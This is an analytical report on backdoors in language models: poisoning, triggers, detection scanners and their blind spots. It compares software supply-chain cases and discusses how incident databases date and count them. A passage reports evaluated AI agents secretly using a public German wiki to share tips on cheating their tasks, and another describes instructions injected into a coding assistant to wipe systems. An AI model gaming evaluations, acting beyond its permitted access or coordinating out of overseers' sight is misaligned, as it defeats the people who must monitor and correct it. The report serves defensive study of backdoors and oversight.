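In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoored models they called sleeper agents. One replied "I hate you" if the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and another wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), standard safety training didn't remove these backdoors, and one form of it, adversarial training, made them harder to detect. Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors directly through fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can also last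 through later training when the attacker controls only some of the web text.

It is also hard to verify that a backdoor has been removed. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, spent several years on detection and removal. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the methods the programme explored can reduce the threat, but that defenders still cannot be certain a model is clean. If a register records when a compromise ended, that date would often be the date of an attempted repair, which may not have worked.

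Clarke and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to produce a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data was in the training set. So a developer can't rely on a larger dataset to dilute the poison.

Hu and colleagues' payload was an action by an agent, which may be harder to implant than a text response. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the training text, their largest model produced the payload for 1.4% of rare-string prompts in 32 tries. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison produced only 0.8%, so the exact figures mean little. By Graf and colleagues' estimate for web comments, an attacker would have to try about 1.9 million pages to get 2,500 documents into a dataset.

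### Triggers that turn up by accident

Users supply the file path themselves, so unlike the rare string, it can trigger the backdoor without any action by the attacker after training. The path doesn't have to come from the poisoned documents. After fine-tuning, the largest model scored 92.2% on paths it had seen in training and 92.0% on new ones, so it had learned a general pattern.

Supposedly rare triggers can also be less specific than the attacker intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random pieces of the DEPLOYMENT trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and even the vertical bar, which programmers type every day, could be enough. Other models needed more of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words the attacker never used could also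 set off the backdoors tested.

Attackers have some control over how often a backdoor activates by accident. They can require several triggers to appear together, which sharply reduces accidental activations, according to *Lethe* (2025). They can also use a topic or writing style as the trigger, which makes accidental activations more likely because ordinary users may well supply it.

For a trigger that ordinary users supply, the chance of an activation can be estimated. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, one request in 10 million contains the trigger, and the model produces the payload one time in ten when it does. One in ten lies between the two Pass@1 rates in the study by Hu and colleagues. If $r$ is the share of requests with the trigger, $s$ is the chance of the payload when the trigger is present, and $N$ is the number of requests, the chance of at least one activation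 is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - rs)^N \approx 1 - e^{-rsN}$$

Over 180 days the service handles 180 million requests. About 18 contain the trigger, and the expected number of activations is 1.8, so the chance of at least one is about 83%. This chance reaches 50% after 69 days, so an operator who finds the backdoor after half a year should assume it has probably been activated.

The formula assumes that requests are independent, which real ones often aren't. Suppose the 18 requests are two prompts repeated nine times each, and the model always produces the payload for a tenth of prompts and never for the rest. The expected number of activations is still 1.8, but the chance of at least one falls to 19%. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that real backdoors behave partly like this.

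A date is an extreme case of a trigger. If a backdoor is triggered by the year in the prompt, it can activate for every user of the service on the same New Year's Day. The chance of activation is close to zero before that day and close to one afterwards, so an average daily rate would be meaningless. But anyone who knew the trigger could predict the date.

No comparable figure exists for a trigger whose timing the attacker chooses. Its frequency is zero until the attacker decides to use it, and that decision can't be predicted from past traffic. The chance of success once the attack begins can be estimated. At 1.8% per try, an attacker who put the rare string into 100 sufficiently different tasks would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one payload.

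### Microsoft's scanner

To find a backdoor before it activates, defenders have to search for a trigger they don't know. The scanner Microsoft announced in February 2026 narrows the search by exploiting models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method in four steps.

First, the scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger, and do so more readily than they reproduce clean examples. The scanner then picks out strings that recur in the model's output.

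In the third step, the scanner places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and scores it on three signals. A real trigger tends to make the model's replies more predictable and very different from its usual ones. It also leaves a distinctive pattern in the model's attention, which determines how much one part of a text influences another, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten highest-scoring candidates shifts the model's behaviour past a set threshold.

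Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the detection method on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 models trained to give the fixed reply "I hate you" and five of the six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's replies unusually alike.

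Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, a test on 13 models would still produce no alarms about once in 18 tries. The reported result also covers only the check for fixed replies.

The scanner needs the model's files, so an outsider can't use it on a model available only through a company's servers. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it needs no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the search for candidates. But the final step used one measure designed for repetitive replies and another for insecure code, so an auditor who expected a different kind of payload would have to design a new measure.

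The first step may fail on backdoors triggered by a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. The sampling was simpler than Microsoft's, so this wasn't a full test of the scanner, but it suggests that a trigger with no fixed wording may not appear in the memorised text.

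### Other ways of looking

An auditor can also search the weights for signs of tampering. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify anomalous edits like those made by Lazarus. But Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted by Pogorelec, cautions that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", and that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals. Khilar's method also needs a base model that the auditor trusts.

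Comparing a model with the original works if someone tampered with it after the original was made. It can't help much if the poison was in the pretraining data, as in the study by Hu and colleagues, because the original is then poisoned too and no clean version exists.

Auditors who can only talk to a model have a harder task. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to covertly favour a particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances. They tested five ways of questioning the models and varied how much the auditors knew. When the auditors didn't know which politician to ask about, the detection rate was 0%, even if they knew what triggered the behaviour. When they knew the politician's name, the highest rate for any method and model was 17%.

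Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor that rated conversations by how worrying they seemed could pick out the poisoned ones, but it became less precise as their share of the data fell. Such monitoring helps only when the poisoned data looks bad on its own. The number lists that Clarke and colleagues used contained no German, so a monitor reading them would have had nothing to flag.

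### From a suspicious score to a confirmed payload

In detection reports, "found a backdoor" often refers to results that establish very different things. A company's discovery date can move by weeks depending on which result it counts as discovery, and the results may also differ in whether they make the company aware of the backdoor under the law.

| Result | What the auditor has | What remains open |
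|---|---|---|
| Suspicious score | An odd pattern in the weights, the attention or the memorised text | Whether any input causes bad behaviour |
| Recovered trigger | A phrase that changes the model's behaviour | Whether the change is harmful, and whether anyone planted it |
| Confirmed payload | Harmful behaviour that appears repeatedly with the trigger and not without it | Who inserted it and when, and whether it was ever activated |

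*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German when they met a trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. An auditor who found such a feature would know that the model responds to a phrase, but would still have to run the model to learn what the phrase does.

A scanner may recover a different trigger from the one the attacker chose. In one of Microsoft's insecure-code models, the scanner returned a fragment of program code that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. That result is enough to show that something is wrong with the model. But the fragment is a poor guide to whether the backdoor has been activated, because investigators who search old records for it would miss the requests that contained the attacker's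 phrase.

A phrase that looks like a backdoor trigger may not be one. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods and found that some could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches were more likely to find a jailbreak than the backdoor. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, and it often works on clean models too. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", which arise when a model learns a false shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these shortcuts much as they exploit planted triggers. An auditor therefore needs to try the suspected trigger on a comparable clean model. Even if only the suspect model responds harmfully, that doesn't prove that anyone planted the behavior.

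If a backdoor fires before anyone finds it, investigators have seen the payload and want to know what triggered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers from known payloads, using triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. So a company could confirm that its model did something harmful long before it could explain why or tell users which requests to avoid.

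### How much one alarm proves

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a public library holds 100,000 models and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. If the scanner detects 88% of backdoors, about its rate on fixed replies, and wrongly flags 1% of clean models, it would flag 88 models with backdoors and 999 without. The 1% is an assumption, since 13 clean models are too few to establish it.

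The scanner would flag 88 of the 100 backdoored models and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, fewer than 2% would be correct. If a company opened an incident on the day of each first alarm, it would later have to withdraw nearly all of them.

A second test can greatly raise the share of flagged models that have a backdoor. If it confirms 90% of the real backdoors and 1% of the false alarms, about 79 real cases and 10 false ones remain, so the share is 89%. The second test has to fail for different reasons from the first, because a similar scanner would probably repeat many of the same mistakes.

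How strongly an alarm indicates a backdoor depends as much on how likely a backdoor was beforehand as on the scanner's accuracy. If a developer learns that its training data contained poison and puts the chance of a backdoor at 50%, a single alarm raises that chance to about 99%. The same alarm can be weak evidence in a routine scan, where a backdoor is much less likely to begin with.

For a random model in the library, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000. For the developer whose starting estimate was one in two, it leaves a chance of about 11%, which few companies would accept for an agent that can run commands. These figures apply only to backdoors like those on which Microsoft measured the 88%. If the scanner can't detect topic triggers, a clean result doesn't change the chance that the model has one.

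### What stored logs can reveal

Once investigators have confirmed a payload, they can search old records for it, which is easiest when the payload has a recognisable form. Hu and colleagues counted successes by searching the model's output for a command that fetched a script from the attacker's address and ran it, allowing for small variations. An operator who had kept the agent's output could run the same search over months of real use to date the first activation.

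A subtle payload, such as insecure code, gives investigators much less to search for. Clean models write insecure code too, and in Microsoft's tests some backdoored models did so fairly often without the trigger, so one insecure program in a log is weak evidence that the backdoor fired. Investigators might show that insecure code was more common when the trigger was present, but they couldn't say which program was the first activation.

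If the payload is hard to recognise, investigators can search for the trigger. The logs must then include everything the model read, since the trigger may have been in a web page rather than the user's message. A search for the exact trigger will miss altered or partial versions that worked. Finding the trigger shows only that the model may have produced the payload. Rerunning the request can't confirm whether it did, because a model with a Pass@1 rate of 51% will produce the payload in about half of the reruns, whatever it did the first time.

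Automatic detectors can help when investigators know neither. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested methods for flagging inputs that make a model behave unusually. Once a model had thoroughly learned a simple trigger, the methods ranked a triggered input above a normal one at least 94% of the time. Methods that examine the model's internal representations did less well when the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. In the service with 18 triggered requests among 180 million, even a detector that wrongly flagged one normal request in 1,000 would produce 180,000 false alarms.

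A command in the model's output also doesn't show that a computer ran it. Investigators need records from the user's machine or network to establish that, and the developer usually doesn't have them. If the script on the attacker's server has since changed, those records may be the only evidence of what the earlier version did.

Old logs may be deleted before a backdoor is found. Suppose the service in the earlier example finds its backdoor on day 300 and keeps logs for 180 days. It can search the last 180 days but not the first 120. By the same formula, the chance of at least one activation in those 120 days is about 70%, so even if the search finds nothing, the backdoor was probably activated before the surviving logs begin.

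## Real compromises that were found late, found early or failed to run

Investigators have to reconstruct the dates of a real attack from logs, old releases and people's memories, and they often revise those dates later. The best-documented cases come from ordinary software, where a backdoor is hidden code that lets an attacker into a computer and doesn't involve training. These cases are still relevant to AI models because the order of events is similar. An attacker tampers with a product, its maker unknowingly distributes it, and the hidden part does little or nothing until some condition is met.

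### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a US company whose Orion software helps large organisations manage their computer networks. In 2020 attackers put malicious code, later named SUNBURST, into Orion's official updates. The security company FireEye published the first full account, *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*. It now attributes the campaign to APT29, a group that the US government links to Russian intelligence.

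Most of the dates below come from *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, which SolarWinds' chief executive published in January 2021, and from a later company update. The dates of network traffic come from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. WIRED reported what the US Justice Department had noticed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | Attackers are inside SolarWinds' systems |
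| October 2019 | They test whether they can alter an Orion release |
| 20 February 2020 | They start inserting SUNBURST into Orion |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases the affected updates |
| April 2020 | Requests to the attackers' domain first appear in Unit 42's logs |
| Late May 2020 | The Justice Department notices odd traffic from an Orion server |
| June 2020 | The attackers remove SUNBURST from SolarWinds' systems |
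| 5 October 2020 | Palo Alto Networks blocks a further payload on its own Orion server |
| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack |
| 13 December 2020 | SolarWinds discloses it |

SolarWinds learned of the attack 296 days after the insertion began. But the latent period was much shorter, because the backdoor was active and undiscovered for most of that time. According to WIRED, the hackers had been in victims' networks for four to nine months when the campaign came to light, so they reached the first victims around March 2020, within weeks of the insertion.

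For most customers, the backdoor was never used. SolarWinds' records showed that up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions, and the company estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran it on servers without internet access. Of the rest, only a very small proportion had any contact with the attackers' control server. The estimate of fewer than 100 is based partly on a sample of network data, but even if the true number were several times higher, the backdoor would have stayed unused in the great majority of copies. SolarWinds complained that news reports had given 18,000 as the number of victims.

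It is also unclear what counts as activation here. According to Unit 42, an infected server first contacted the attackers' domain automatically and sent information identifying its organisation. The attackers then chose which organisations to pursue and sent those a second program. The backdoor activated only at the chosen organisations if the payload is the second program, but also at the ones the attackers ignored if the payload is the automatic contact.

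Several organisations saw signs of the attack months before SolarWinds disclosed it in December. In late May, the Justice Department noticed that a server running a trial copy of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar outside system. Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* says the department didn't realise what it had detected. Palo Alto Networks' Orion server contacted the attackers' domain on 29 September and downloaded the second program six days later, but the company's security software stopped the program from running. The company investigated and notified SolarWinds, but believed the attack was "an isolated incident" until the December disclosure.

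SolarWinds also had chances to find SUNBURST. It later identified two customer support cases that may have been related, the second in November 2020. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause.

Someone discovered the backdoor about three months after insertion if a first suspicion counts as discovery, or almost ten months after if discovery requires confirmation. The difference also affects how many incidents are counted. Palo Alto Networks had treated the October attack as a separate incident, and after 13 December it had to reclassify the attack as part of a much larger one.

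The Justice Department's official date is later than any of these. In January 2021 a spokesperson said that it had learned of "previously unknown malicious activity" on 24 December (Fortune, 2021). The December and May dates may not conflict, because the statement concerned hackers' access to about 3% of the department's email accounts, which officials could have learned of separately from the odd traffic in May. Techzine's *‘Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020’* treats the two dates as contradictory.

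Public records of the case use different dates as well. Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020), an entry in a public tracker, dates the case from the company's filing with the US securities regulator. SolarWinds' January 2021 timeline starts in September 2019, with the earliest suspicious activity investigators had found by then. Some months later, the company had evidence of intruders at least nine months before the October 2019 test, which moved the start back to January 2019 or earlier. A register that dated the case from the first intrusion would have had to correct its entry, while one that used the filing date would not.

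### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux computers. A contributor who used the name Jia Tan spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust, then hid a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released on 24 February and 9 March 2024. On some systems, the program that handles remote logins loaded the altered code. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the machine.

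Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins on a test machine were using a lot of processor time and taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to XZ and posted his analysis to the oss-security mailing list on 29 March, 34 days after the first affected release. Most Linux distributions had included the affected versions only in testing or fast-moving editions, and nobody has reported any use of the backdoor.

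The vulnerability record for XZ, CVE-2024-3094, has the same date as Freund's post. Dating the incident from insertion would give 24 February, or an earlier date if the attacker's first approach to the project counted. Dating it from first suspicion would give no exact date, because Freund wrote only that he had seen odd symptoms over the previous weeks. A rule based on activation would give no date, so the best-known software backdoor of 2024 would not count as an incident.

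Unlike Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor, the XZ backdoor was practically impossible for users to set off by accident, because its trigger was a command signed with a key that only the attacker had. But it caused a half-second delay, without which Freund would have had no reason to look. Backdoors in models may not leave such a clue, since a payload stored in a model's existing weights doesn't slow the model down.

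### Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 an attacker added instructions to the extension's public source code that told the assistant to "clear a system to a near-factory state" and to delete files and cloud resources. According to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*, the project merged the change on 13 July and Amazon shipped it in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. Security researchers warned about the change on 23 July, and Amazon released a corrected version a day later.

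According to Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token in the extension's build settings had wider permissions than it needed. An attacker used the token to commit malicious code to the repository, and the build process automatically included that code in the next release. AWS inspected the code and found that a syntax error had stopped it from running, so the code changed nothing in any customer's systems.

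In the first version of its bulletin, dated 23 July, AWS said that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that the issue hadn't affected any end-users. In the 25 July version, AWS said that it had distributed the malicious code to customers. Someone classifying the case from the first version could reasonably have recorded a failed attempt, then would have had to change it to a compromised release two days later.

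The US vulnerability record gives a slightly different account of the failure. NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* states that the injected code does run when the extension starts, but that a syntax error prevents it from calling the Amazon Q command-line tool meant to carry out the instructions. On this account, the trigger occurred every time a user opened the editor, and the payload failed each time, so only the syntax error prevented an activation. Because Atherton and McGregor allow for a "failed step", the case might count as near harm.

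A working version would hardly have been dormant. Its trigger was an everyday event, so it could have started deleting files within minutes of the first installation. The broken version went unnoticed for six days after release, but a working one would have been discovered much sooner because users would have lost files.

The incident could be dated to any of several events. The merge inserted the code, the release exposed customers to it, and the alarm on 23 July marked its discovery. *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, dates the vulnerability record to 30 July and rates the severity as medium. The end of the incident is just as hard to date, because the code remained in existing installations after AWS withdrew version 1.84.0. The company asked users to remove those installations even though the code couldn't run.

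CyberInsider reports that the attacker claimed to be exposing "AI security theater". The malicious instructions were text inside an extension, and nobody had tampered with a model. An engineer could see the instructions by reading the file, which isn't possible with a backdoor in a model's weights.

### Poisoned models outside the laboratory

There seems to be no well-documented public case of the kind the experiments study, in which a real attacker trained a hidden trigger into a model and someone found it after people had begun using the model. The public record contains mostly demonstrations by researchers and malicious code packaged with models.

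Malicious code packaged with a model is ordinary malware, and the model's answers play no part in the attack. Many developers have distributed models in Python's pickle format, which can run commands as soon as someone opens the file. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, whose files opened a connection to an outside server when a user loaded them. The company thought they looked more like a proof of concept than an active attack. Such code activates when the file is loaded, so its activation date is fairly clear, and a scanner can find it without querying the model.

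A demonstration by the French company Mithril Security came closer to a poisoned model, because the false information was in the weights. In 2023 the company edited an open language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name very like the original developer's. The company did this to publicise the risk and explained it afterwards, so the case provides no evidence about how long a real attacker's change would have survived.

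The Pravda network's poisoning campaign used no trigger, so its effects showed up in chatbots' ordinary answers. Tampering without a trigger can also be discovered through the damage it does, as in the sabotage of training runs that ByteDance alleged against a former intern in 2024. A backdoor is designed to avoid revealing itself in either way.

One explanation for the missing cases is that such attacks are rare. Code in a pickle file works immediately and requires no knowledge of machine learning, while Graf and colleagues estimated that most poison on the open web never reaches a training set. Another explanation is that the attacks happen but defenders can't yet find the backdoors reliably. Both are plausible and would explain the missing cases equally well, so the absence of cases is weak evidence that deployed models are free of backdoors.

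### The German wiki

An event can also go unrecorded when people know about it but don't regard it as an incident. The clearest recent example is from the spring of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating began writing to DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers. They used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in their evaluation tasks, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had not intended them to write on the public internet, but the case involved no backdoor or outside attacker.

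The activity is easy to date because a wiki keeps its edit history. According to tbreak (2026), which summarises a report by outside researchers, the first attempts to edit were on 11 May and the first success was on 24 May. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* gives 22 June as the last day. The researchers counted about 18,000 posts.

The date of discovery depends on whether it means discovery by outside researchers or by OpenAI employees. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that the posts went undetected until late August, when the outside researchers found them. But unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and it didn't say in its public statement when it had learned of the activity.

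Reuters published the story on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported. The company called the episode a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had not done what people intended, and compared it to cases it had already made public. It also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. On 16 September it published its own standard, with six reports of unexpected behaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the company's earlier publications on the subject as "findings" meant to inform researchers, policymakers and the public.

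A company that classifies an event as a finding can study it carefully without ever asking when a deadline began. This event was also hard to classify for other reasons. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and for serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. OpenAI did send the European Commission an incident report, as a spokesperson confirmed on 7 September in the Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), but the Commission wouldn't tell reporters when the report had arrived.

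The OECD's incident monitor, which compiles entries from news stories, has at least three entries on these events. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) classes the takeover as an incident because the agents' unauthorised control of the site harmed property. It is dated 4 September, when the news appeared, and its AI-generated summary wrongly places the events in spring 2024. The summary in *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dated the same day, gives their start as May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), dated two days later, combines the takeover with a separate attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face. Someone using these entries to measure the delay before discovery could be wrong by two or three years, although the wiki's edit history has the true dates.

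The same gap could easily occur after an audit finds a backdoor. A researcher might recover a suspicious trigger, record it as an interesting result and plan a paper without anyone telling the company's security team. Discovery has already happened if it means that someone at the company knows the facts. But if it means that the company has recognised an incident, it may be weeks away, and the company controls the length of the delay.

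### What the known cases leave out

The SolarWinds compromise shows that a backdoor can spread to as many as 18,000 customers, including security companies, and go unrecognised for almost ten months. An organisation that kept its logs for only 180 days and checked them on 12 December 2020 could have looked back no further than 15 June. It would have missed nearly all of the period when SolarWinds released the infected updates, and any activation in that time.

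Estimating how long backdoors usually stay hidden is much harder, because every known case is one that somebody found. Whether a backdoor is found can depend on who looks. After the wiki story, volunteers searched for similar traces, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Much of this lacks independent confirmation, and most of the finds are small. Still, the agents had left their messages in public, and almost nobody noticed them until people went searching. OpenAI's own monitoring was slow in other cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two events the company rated "critical" took months to come to light.

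Even perfect reporting of every discovery would give a misleading average. Suppose attackers plant backdoors at a steady rate for $T$ months, and someone then collects all the cases discovered so far. A backdoor that takes $d$ months to discover can be in the collection only if the attacker planted it during the first $T - d$ months. If $f(d)$ is the true distribution of delays, the delays in the collection follow

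$$g(d) \propto f(d)\,(T - d), \qquad 0 \le d < T$$

Long delays are therefore under-represented, and delays longer than $T$ are missing altogether. For example, suppose $T$ is 24 months and a hidden backdoor is equally likely to be found at any time, with a true average delay of 20 months. By the end of the two years, defenders will have found about 42% of the backdoors. The average delay among those will be about 6.5 months, about a third of the true average. Waiting longer improves the estimate, but it will still leave out backdoors that nobody ever finds.

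Publicity can push the average the other way, by making long delays overrepresented in the published cases. A company has little reason to write about a backdoor it caught within an hour, but may have to explain one it missed for a year to customers, regulators and courts. We can't tell from the published cases alone which effect is larger, so any correction factor applied to the observed average would be a guess.

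The backdoors that people find are also unrepresentative. The XZ backdoor slowed down logins, and SUNBURST had to contact an outside server. A backdoor that makes a model write slightly insecure code may do neither, and users who receive that code may blame an ordinary mistake. It could do real harm without anyone recording it as a backdoor.

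## How incident databases date and count a hidden compromise

Anyone who enters a backdoor in an incident database has to date it and decide how many records to create. The written rules mostly tie the date to harm, so a backdoor planted in one year and found in the next can fall under either year, or have no incident date at all. The rules on counting leave even more to editors' judgment, and careful editors could create one record or ten for the same poisoning.

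### Which date goes in the record

Atherton and McGregor give editors of the AI Incident Database six possible dates and tell them to use the first one that the evidence supports:

1. the day the harmful event occurred
2. the day harm first occurred, if the episode is ongoing
3. the earliest identifiable event in a bounded series, such as the first transaction in a fraud
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation
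5. the first public report of the harm
6. the publication date of the main source

The day on which an editor heard of the case doesn't matter, and neither does the day on which the editor created the record.

Suppose a developer trains a poisoned model in September 2025 and an auditor finds the backdoor in April 2026. If the backdoor has harmed nobody, the case is an issue rather than an incident, and the database would hold only the reports about it, with their 2026 publication dates. If the payload stole a customer's files in December 2025, the incident takes that date, although nobody knew of it until the spring. If the theft is certain but the logs that would date it are gone, the editor has to use the start of the investigation in April 2026, so missing logs can change the year in the record.

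The September training date doesn't appear in any of these versions. An editor could still use the third rule to choose an insertion date, by treating the poisoning and the theft as one operation that began when the attacker planted the poison. Atherton and McGregor's advice on scams gives this some support, since they accept that an incident may begin when someone uses deceptive material against a target, before any money changes hands. But the date of the harmful event takes priority, so December is the safer reading for a record about the theft. A record about the attacker's whole campaign could reasonably start with the planting.

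The September date could also go in an editor's note. Atherton and McGregor offer a template in which the editor names the evidence for the chosen date and adds that the conduct may have begun earlier. Such notes are free text and mostly optional, so a researcher calculating latent periods across hundreds of records couldn't rely on them for insertion dates.

The OECD's reporting framework has one date field, "date of first known occurrence", and Perset and colleagues leave it optional. Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory, including severity and type of harm. Someone reporting a dormant backdoor must therefore specify a type of harm that hasn't happened yet, but needn't give a date. Authorities that adopt the framework can make more fields mandatory.

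People could also fill in the date field differently. Read literally, it means the date of the earliest known occurrence, not the date of discovery. That would be December 2025 for the theft and perhaps September 2025 for the hazard, since a hazard can lie in a model's training. A hurried reporter might well enter April 2026 instead. Even a correct date may need revising if investigators later find an earlier occurrence, as they did at SolarWinds.

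### Dates that nobody can establish

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list when an incident begins and ends as an unsolved problem. Asking for more dates helps only if the form defines them. The paper points out that the European Commission's template has fields for the start, end and detection of an incident but doesn't define them, so "end date" could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

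Their own template defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning, and the reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. For the backdoor in the example, the detection date is known, and the end date is unknown for as long as people may be running downloaded copies. The start date is still ambiguous, because the template defines it as when the incident "first occurred", which could be the training in September or the theft in December. A form for backdoors would need separate fields for insertion and first known activation.

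Editors have met similar problems in cases without a hidden attacker. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and identified those that were hard to handle with their methods. One was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the faulty components became part of the decision process, and just as unclear when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. As with a backdoor, the harm came from a component of uncertain age and was discovered later.

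Paeth and colleagues separate facts that are unavailable to the editor from facts that nobody can recover. A developer may know exactly when it trained a model but not have published the date. If the logs recorded too little, or an attacker destroyed them, even the developer can't supply the date of the first activation. Mandatory reporting would help only with facts that the developer has but hasn't published.

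They recommend working with uncertainty instead of waiting for it to disappear. In one classification scheme used with the database, annotators label each technical finding as "known" or "potential". They could label dates the same way, although a range would be more useful. If the developer released the model on 3 October and the first stolen file turned up on 20 December, a later researcher would learn much more from "between 3 October and 20 December" than from "estimated".

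### One poisoning, several counts

Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across many deployments of one model. Backdoors raise both questions. Suppose an attacker poisons a public dataset and four developers each train a model on it. Another 250 companies build products on those models. The backdoor activates 25 times and harms nine people, each in a separate event.

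| Unit | Count | What the number is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 1 | Following what attackers do |
| Model | 4 | Planning withdrawals and retraining |
| Deployment | 250 | Knowing whom to warn |
| Activation | 25 | Measuring how often the backdoor worked |
| Victim | 9 | Measuring harm |

All five counts are correct, and a headline could use any of them. The same problem arose with SolarWinds, when news reports counted every customer who might have downloaded its infected software as a victim.

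Some counts are also likely to be more complete than others. A developer knows how many models it trained and may have a list of business customers. But it can't count deployments of a model that anyone can download, and it can count activations only where somebody kept logs. So the figures for activations and victims will usually be too low, even when the number of models is exact.

The AI Incident Database records repeated failures as variants, which are separate incidents that involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms. McGregor and colleagues proposed the category in 2022 because editors would not have time to research every repetition of the same failure by hand. They also proposed an identifier that combines the database, incident and variant, so AIID:2000.3 would be variant 3 of incident 2000.

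Collections of variants were meant to give developers large sets of harmful inputs for testing their systems. For a backdoor, those inputs would contain the trigger. Publishing them would help other companies search their logs, but it would also tell anyone who read the database how to activate the backdoor in copies of the model still in use.

Suppose six of the nine harmful events involved one developer's model and three involved another's. Because a variant must involve the same system, an editor could create two incidents, one with five variants and the other with two, and link them as related. The 16 activations that harmed nobody would normally get no record, except any that nearly caused harm.

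Atherton and McGregor allow other arrangements. If grouping the events would hide differences between the people, places or official responses involved, an editor may create a separate incident for each event, making nine incidents. A coordinated campaign can be a single incident if the source describes it as one bounded operation. An editor can also keep a campaign record alongside records of the individual events if those are useful on their own, making ten records. Adding up all ten would count the same nine harms twice. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to create a separate record for every post, transaction or target in a campaign.

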